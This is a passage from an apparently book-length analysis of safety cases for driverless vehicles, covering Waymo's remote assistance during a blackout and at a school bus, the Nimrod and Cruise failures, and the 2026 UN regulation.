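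To see why this works, pick any of the 200 events and pretend that it came last. It would have been new to the company only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, and that is true of 20 events out of 200. The algebra gives nearly the same answer. If a kind makes up a share *p* of all surprises, the chance that it has not appeared in *N* events is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the next event is new is therefore the sum, over all kinds, of

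*p*(1 − *p*)^*N*

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Dividing by *N* gives the sum of

*p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

The two differ only by one event in the exponent, which hardly matters when *N* is large. The method doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist, which makes it attractive for unknown-unsafe scenarios. Waymo already tracks how often it discovers new kinds of dangerous scenario when it approves a release, and this method would be one way to turn that record into a probability.

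The estimate assumes that events are independent, and Waymo's freeway entries show how wrong that assumption can be. The 13 listed entries are of two kinds, six past ramp signs and seven between cones. Both kinds occurred more than once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero. But the cars entered in clusters. Counting dates instead of cars leaves three events, two in Phoenix and one in the Bay Area. One kind then occurs only once, and the estimate becomes one in three. Thirteen entries are too few for a good estimate anyway, but a larger log would have the same problem if hundreds of cars with the same software met the same closure. In November, a car met a traffic break, which was neither kind.

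The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. An analyst who treats cones, barrels, signs and flashing arrows separately will find many more new kinds than one who groups all work zones together. The company should choose the categories before it looks at the results, and it should separate situations that need different fixes.

Like a count of miles, a log covers only the software and roads that produced it, so Waymo could not have used an older log to foresee problems with its September release. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a 1 percent chance of a new kind of surprise might mean a 1 percent chance of an awkward stop or of a road worker's death.

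Finally, the log contains only events that somebody noticed. If a car passes a school bus in a city without bus cameras, and neither the company nor a bystander notices, the event is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. A company that looks less carefully may therefore record fewer new kinds of event and get a more reassuring estimate.

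## Waymo's remote assistants in a blackout and at a school bus

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, but their software can send questions to the company's remote assistants in uncertain situations. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent questions at once that some stood in intersections waiting for a reply. Three weeks later, a remote assistant gave a car in Austin a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

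### Advice on request

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office released Waymo's reply in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. According to Waymo's reply, the car's software sends a question, and Waymo's system passes it to a free assistant who is certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile the software stays in control, and it settles the "vast majority" of questions itself before anyone replies. Nobody watches any one car continuously. After each question, the assistant returns to a pool, and their next question may come from a different car.

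Remote assistance most resembles approving, one of the overseer's three jobs, except that the software chooses what to submit. An assistant, like the alarm in Uber's car, can't help with a danger that the software has missed.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

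According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle, so the cars must do most of their driving without help.

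All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a trade secret and would reveal little anyway, since the cars resolve most of them alone. A raw count could mislead, as California's disengagement counts did, but Waymo could instead publish how many answers its cars acted on. Without that figure, outsiders can't estimate how often the cars act on wrong answers.

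### A third of San Francisco goes dark

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The software can do this alone, but it sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and the check had worked in smaller outages.

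The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission and the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The time of the mayor's text comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cope |
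| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance; a stopped Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire; ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold |
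| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts counted the stops as cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so fewer than 1,593 were long waits for an assistant. It has not published the number of those waits or the length of the stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that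 three weeks after the blackout, Waymo would not give even the total, citing trade secrets.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The public made about 40 percent more 911 calls than usual that day. The overloaded hotline was a known problem, although Waymo described the blackout as a "novel challenge". According to SFMTA, dispatchers had called the hotline five times one afternoon in June 2025 and got no effective help until the mayor texted the company.

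California's new reports on immobilized cars would not include most of these stops, because they cover only cars that someone had to come and move. A car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove on would not be counted. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two other cars.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a level 4 car should reach a minimal risk condition unaided, so a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for an assistant, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Interiano's letter describes a better fallback for Aurora's trucks, which are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds for whatever reason. Waymo promises in its letter that its cars can pull over if they lose the connection. In San Francisco, the connection seems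 to have worked, but the assistants were busy and some cars waited.

The staffing failed, but the cars' software was also partly to blame because it had no good way to handle a late answer from a remote assistant. Koopman, by contrast, blamed operational management rather than the software, according to Fortune (2025).

### Why ample staff can suddenly be too few

Suppose a company has 800 cars in one city and 20 assistants, roughly Waymo's worldwide ratio. An assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a question, and the car stands still until it gets the answer. On an ordinary day, each car asks one question per hour of driving, independently of the others. On average, fewer than seven assistants are busy, and only about one question in 50,000 has to wait for a free one. A manager might cut staff based on these figures.

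Then the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal and asks for confirmation after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send about 145 questions a minute, but 20 assistants can answer only 40. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car asks nothing new. With *N* cars, *c* assistants and *s* minutes per answer, each car gets one answer every *Ns*/*c* minutes once all the assistants are busy. If it drives for *T* minutes between questions, it spends the rest of that time standing still:

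time standing = *Ns*/*c* − *T* = 800 × 0.5 ÷ 20 − 5 = 15 minutes

| Driving time between questions | Time standing per question | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (ordinary day) | 30 seconds | 7 |
| 25 minutes | Just over 30 seconds | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |

The cars can ask for help more than twice as often as usual with hardly any effect on the delay. But once all the assistants are busy, the delay grows from seconds to minutes. If every signal went dark at the same moment, half the cars in the bottom row would be stopped within six minutes, so extra staff who took half an hour to log in would arrive too late. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars stopped, and the company would need about four times as many assistants to keep up.

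If the 800 cars shared a pool of 70 assistants with 2,200 cars in other cities, the time they spend standing would fall to about two and a half minutes. But cars in cities with working traffic lights would then wait as long for answers as the 800 do.

Waymo's cars in San Francisco requested help at only some dark signals, and their delays were far milder than those in the bottom row. But the example leaves out ways a jam can make itself worse. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing. If assistants take requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance has to wait behind hundreds that are blocking nobody.

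Waymo's main change lets it mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars enough context to cross more dark signals without asking a remote assistant. In the example, going from a question every five minutes to one every 25 removes the jam without new staff, but it also removes most of the human checks. Whether that makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often assistants used to stop a car from going at the wrong moment, which Waymo has not published.

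Waymo also added an alarm for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic signals. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo representatives at a city hearing in March 2026 described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. They said they had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. They would not commit to feeding the fire department's messages about areas to avoid directly into Waymo's software. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to set up a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

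Zoox has a simpler safeguard. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example, 20 assistants could handle requests from about 200 cars during the blackout, so the company would have to take three-quarters of its fleet off the road. It would lose a lot of rides, but the safeguard works even if nobody knows why the cars are requesting help.

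### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin came upon a school bus stopped on the other side of the road, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited, four other cars passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

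Waymo had already changed its software because of earlier illegal passes, and this time the software correctly stopped the car, but the human assistant's answer undid that decision. The federal recall query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Regulators will have to separate software errors from cases like this one, because better driving software does not stop an assistant from misreading a picture.

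All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and the case is a clear counterexample. But Waymo's letter also includes a narrower claim, that the software refuses unsafe *path suggestions*, and the company says it tests this with every release. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software can check a path this way because the car's sensors detect whether anyone is there. It can't check an answer about flashing lights as easily, because it sent the question only because it couldn't reliably interpret the sensor data itself.

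Markey's office also asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence might explain the mistake. Neither seems likely. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan, and Waymo puts the typical delay from its American centres at only 150 milliseconds each way. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said no.

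Waymo could make such mistakes rarer by letting the car act on a "no" only if a second assistant agrees. A "yes" would not need a second opinion, because a wrong one only makes the car wait briefly, whereas a wrong "no" could kill a child. If each assistant wrongly says no once in 1,000 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so once in a million times. The real gain would be smaller, because a blurred image could mislead both of them. Second opinions also take up assistants' time, which Waymo lacked in the blackout.

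### What a safety case must show about the assistants

A safety case for a driverless service that uses remote assistants has to include the claim that they rarely give dangerous answers. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and speed, checks samples of their work, and withdraws the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they retrain. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme and found that it followed an industry guide to best practice. These are good procedures, but the safety case needs the error rate they produce, especially for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

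Waymo could measure its assistants' error rate much more easily than its rate of fatal crashes. It already trains assistants on recordings of real events, so it could test them on recordings of school buses for which it knows the right answer. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to miles, 3,000 correct answers in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Waymo should mix the recordings in with ordinary work, since people are more careful when they know they are being tested. Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on the number of questions. If the fleet asked about school buses 500 times a day, that rate would produce a wrong answer about every two days.

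The company also has to show that answers arrive in time, and an average is poor evidence for that. If assistants answer a million questions a week in ten seconds each and another 1,600 take ten minutes, the average rises by less than a second. A safety case should therefore give the longest waits and explain what the car does if no answer comes. Stating the delay on the connection, as California requires, isn't enough, because the connection can be fast while every assistant is busy.

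Finally, the company needs evidence that it can handle many requests from cars at once. It should state how many simultaneous requests its staff can answer, test that number in a drill, and repeat the drill as the fleet grows. Waymo acknowledged after the blackout that it was still adapting its confirmation check to its current scale. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans scaled to each fleet and joint exercises with the city to test them. One exercise should assume that an earthquake has cut the mobile network. Smith points out that the cars could then receive no remote assistance, however many people were on duty.

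## Nimrod and Cruise, where accepted safety arguments proved wrong

A safety argument can cover every subject its reviewers ask about and still be wrong. In 2005 Britain's Ministry of Defence had a finished safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. The next year one caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. In 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had California's permission to run driverless robotaxis. One of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

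### A hazard left open

Nimrod XV230 had been refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Fuel probably overflowed, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire extinguisher. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

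Since 2002 the ministry's regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

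BAE's engineers listed the danger from the pipe as hazard H73, so it was not an unknown-unsafe scenario. But they never assessed it properly and marked it "Open" and "Unclassified". They left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, according to the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. For many of these, they wrote only a vague recommendation for further work.

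The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73, a known danger, "Tolerable", though nobody had changed the aircraft. Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

### Three organisations and no reader

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in a speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (*Zen and the Art of Safety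 Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

Three checks are better than one only if each organisation examines the evidence itself. The project team relied on BAE's work and QinetiQ's advice, and QinetiQ relied on BAE, so three signatures meant hardly more checking than one.

The ministry was also distracted. Its logistics organisation aimed to cut costs by 20 percent in about five years, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. In 1998 an official review team had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work, but critics inside the ministry dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' base might have raised similar concerns, but they had no part in the safety case and few of them knew that it existed.

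### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. To anyone who believed that, the safety case was just paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's description of the work as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up old design documents without analysing the aircraft afresh.

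The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind are compatible with one every ten years. The most likely cause of the fire involved the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, which British Aerospace fitted in about 1989. The fleet had therefore flown with it for only about 15 years when the safety case was being written, and 15 years without such a fire are compatible with one every five years.

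The aircraft were also ageing, and they had been flying more because of the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise commissioned two reports on its crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined them into one account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

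At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a traffic light. The light turned green, and a pedestrian on the far side of the intersection started to cross against her signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | The pedestrian | The robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | Crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be gone in time; keeps accelerating |
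| −4.7 | Stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 22 mph | Camera captures the collision; car continues at about 18 mph |
| −2.0 | | Stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.8 | Enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead | Could still avoid her by braking; speeds up slightly |
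| −0.25 | | Starts to brake and steer for an unidentified obstacle |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 19 mph | Records a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.8 | Lies under the car | Stops, then moves off again 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | Her legs have made a wheel slip | Detects the slip and begins to slow |
| 8.8 | Has been under the moving car for 20 feet | Stops for good |

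The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. Cruise's staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But the software had predicted crossing paths almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, and it had more than two further seconds to react before she reached the Cruise car's lane. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but, as in Tempe, the design was not good enough.

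The car's software misclassified the collision as something hitting the car's side because it relied on its tracking of nearby objects in the last moments before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not identify or track them.

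It had also braked in case the obstacle was a person, but its behavior after the impact did not account for that possibility.

### Why pulling over was the dangerous act

The car first stopped with a badly injured woman underneath. It moved again because Cruise had designed it to pull over after this type of collision to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is sensible after an ordinary side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. But when a person is under the car, any movement is worse than staying put.

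The term "minimal risk condition" encourages the mistake because, as Koopman points out, the risk in that condition need not be minimal. A developer might claim in a safety case that the car reaches this condition after every collision, and cite a thousand tests in which it did. Even if the claim were true and the tests genuine, the argument would still rest on an undefended assumption that the car detects what is around and beneath it before it moves.

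Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and saw the pedestrian land on the hood in slightly delayed video, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that waiting for their confirmation before pulling over could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects the car didn't wait because Cruise's designers were reacting to criticism that its robotaxis blocked streets.

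During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars caused trouble by standing still until an assistant answered, whereas Cruise's car did its worst harm by not waiting. Neither stopping nor moving is always safe, so a safety case has to defend each for the circumstances in which the car will use it. After a collision on a 25 mph street, waiting a few seconds does very little harm compared with driving on when somebody may be under the wheels.

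Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit the pedestrian. He thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that its many earlier incidents with emergency crews should have been enough warning. Part of a safety driver's job was to realise when the car's planned response no longer fitted what had happened, and an argument for removing the driver can easily leave this out.

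### What the regulators saw

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, apparently knew of the dragging almost immediately. The crisis team in San Francisco first classified the event as a minor collision, and the first unambiguous message about the dragging reached its chat channel at 3:45 the next morning. By the time Cruise was briefing regulators and journalists, more than 100 of its people, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging.

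| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| San Francisco officials, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| California's DMV, 3 October | According to the DMV, nothing about the dragging |
| NHTSA, 3 October | Reportedly sent the full video, but did not show all of it in the meeting or discuss the dragging |
| NHTSA, written reports after one day and ten days | No mention of the dragging |
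| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

Accounts of the DMV meeting differ. Quinn Emanuel's report blames internet trouble and Cruise's failure to mention the dragging. The California State Assembly paper refers to claims that Cruise paused the video before that part. The law firm did not interview DMV staff, so its report can't settle the matter. On either account, Cruise's people did not point out the dragging to the regulator, though they had called it their "biggest issue".

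The DMV saw the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and eleven employees who had taken part in the briefings left, including the chief executive. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

A safety case that relies on in-service monitoring also relies on the company to report bad news, because a regulator can't reconsider an argument using evidence it hasn't seen. Cruise's own leaders had trouble reconsidering their safety argument. The chief executive, reasoning much as the Nimrod's defenders had, justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the overall safety record.

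### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage this kind of reasoning. She examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised the objections in a 2014 mailing list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Leveson believes that most published safety cases are wrong because of this bias, and that it also affects reviewers, who read somebody else's persuasive argument and have to think of the objections themselves.

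Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents. She considers a fixed procedure immune to confirmation bias because engineers who must follow it cannot choose which evidence the regulator sees.

Safety cases also demand a lot of regulators, who must be able to judge any type of argument a company chooses. Leveson met a European regulator who accepted companies' calculations of risk because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. He had no answer when asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable. By Leveson's count, Britain had about one offshore inspector for every oil rig and Norway about one for every installation. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58.

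Better methods of argument don't answer that objection, because a cleverer notation does not give a regulator more people who can read it.

The claim about fixed procedures is weaker. Haddon-Cave complained that the Nimrod safety case had become a box-ticking exercise, and people can follow a prescribed procedure just as carelessly. In the same discussion, Tracy White, an engineer, objected that someone who has completed a list still has to explain why the list is sufficient for the particular system.

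Rules based on past accidents also can't be written until those accidents have happened. Wilkinson, in a review of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. Wilkinson helped to develop Britain's offshore regime and so has a stake in it, but the point applies more strongly to driverless cars. "Do not move after hitting a person until somebody has checked under the car" would be a good rule now, but a rule-maker would have had little reason to write it before October 2023. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen recommended both rules and safety cases, and a regulator can add to the rules after each accident.

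### Looking for reasons to say no

Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters to counter confirmation bias. That search would have helped Cruise only if its staff had taken the results seriously, and people who call a scenario an "insane hypothetical" may well dismiss it. In the Nimrod case, BAE had already recorded the defeater. A rule that somebody must explicitly accept each open hazard would have shown how many were still open at the handover. But the project team later accepted H73 for bad reasons, so somebody else also has to examine the reasons for acceptance.

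Wilkinson therefore considers rigorous challenge by the regulator most important. Squair (2014), replying to Leveson, wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and would have trusted a safety case more if its authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and giving operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

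The QinetiQ case shows that, besides being formally independent, a useful reviewer has to read the evidence, know the system, and be able to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

Other researchers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Habli and colleagues trace this work back to the 1990s, much of it using Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of connected claims. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true, and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all are true is only 36 percent. But mistakes in the estimates carry through to the result. If the Nimrod team had entered "improbable" for H73 as one chance in a million, the overall result would have looked excellent.

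One can treat a reviewer's approval as evidence in the same way. Suppose 80 percent of the safety cases a regulator receives are sound, and its reviewers approve 95 percent of the sound ones.

| Unsound cases that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved case is sound |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 percent | 97 percent |

In the first row, the review barely improves on the regulator's initial 80 percent. The value of a review depends heavily on how often reviewers approve a bad case, a rate researchers can measure.

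### What the research has measured

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main study they discuss, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, draws on published literature and interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard success stories from large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

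A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, has similar limits, because it reports benefits as perceived by people who had often spent years producing safety cases. It found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture had improved.

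Accident figures are harder to interpret than either side suggests. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, reports that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped after safety cases were introduced. If such accidents used to happen about once a decade, so long a gap is unlikely to be luck. But technology, management and the regulator also changed over the same period, and there was no comparable group of rigs without safety cases.

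Leveson asserted in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim. The British figures he offers in reply begin in the late 1990s, several years after the new rules, so they can't be used to compare safety before and after those rules. Leveson also notes that civil aviation and the American navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that the navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, which makes detailed rules practical, whereas oil platforms differ greatly.

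Habli and colleagues sketch a better study. Researchers would compare aircraft software developed using a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, or the documents the existing aviation standard requires, counting the safety events the software caused over five years. They admit that the study would be expensive and that no company is likely to pay for the same safety work twice.

Testing reviewers should take much less effort. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. Habli and colleagues cite a detailed review process and a catalogue of common fallacies, but these are aids for reviewers and don't measure how many flaws reviewers miss. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation used to write a safety case affects the structure of its argument. The experiment is relevant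 to how bias gets into a safety case, but it didn't test whether a reviewer would catch that bias.

Until somebody measures this, a company can at least compare two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that the second finds about half of all flaws. If so, there are about 20 in total:

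12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 flaws, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both reviewers believe the aircraft is "safe anyway", they will find the same obvious flaws and miss the same awkward ones, and the estimate will be too low.

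## The 2026 United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted rules under which a national authority can approve a driverless car if the manufacturer's safety case persuades it. This is the clearest example so far of legal rules that let a safety argument replace a human driver. California also requires a safety case, but the UN rules are meant for dozens of countries, many of which will have to accept each other's approvals.

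### Two agreements and a waiting period

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on the same requirements twice that day, once under each of two agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185. When one party approves a type of vehicle, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, the rules are called Global Technical Regulation No. 26. This agreement does not require members to recognize each other's approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a member is expected to start putting some or all of such a regulation into its own law or explain in writing why it can't.

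Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to do so to stop it, which means at least 13 of the 62. More than half took part in the June vote and all of those agreed, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it within about a month of the vote, which was too early.)

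### What the manufacturer has to supply

A driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it is vague. The proposed guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it defines this driver and presumes no method better than another, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. One company might model an attentive driver's reaction times, as Waymo does, while another might compare crash rates with those of professional drivers. Since a company can pick the comparison that makes its system look best, the authority has to examine the choice as well as the result.

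The regulations rely less on fixed tests than most vehicle rules do. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that they depend more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A *safety management system* is the set of procedures and responsibilities by which a company finds hazards, deals with them and checks that it has done so. It must cover the driving system's whole life, and the manufacturer must have it audited. This audit assesses the company rather than the vehicle, which is the subject of the safety case. For example, an audit could have exposed Uber's weak supervision of its safety drivers in early 2018. But a well-run company can still build a car that drives badly, so the audit can't replace the safety case.

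The manufacturer supports its safety case with simulations, track tests and trials on public roads. It also has to show that the simulations are credible, for example by running the same manoeuvre on a track and comparing the results. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises several proposals for the guidance on testing. The European Commission suggested judging coverage by the combination of operating environment, the system's driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules. A programme that tested every traffic rule could still include no tests in the rain. The Commission also wanted tests with a realistic range of users, not only engineers. SAE, an engineering society, proposed that the manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision in testing. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

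Once the vehicle is on sale, it must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report certain events. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has also tested several warning signs that come before them, using a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

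The measure is less useful for judging a single trip than it sounds. Suppose an alarm based on it catches 80 percent of the stretches that lead to a crash and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. If one stretch in 100,000 leads to a crash, the alarm will produce about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. The measure is more useful for a whole fleet. If the share of flagged stretches jumps after a software update, the company has a reason to investigate before anybody is hurt.

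### One claim from argument to assessment

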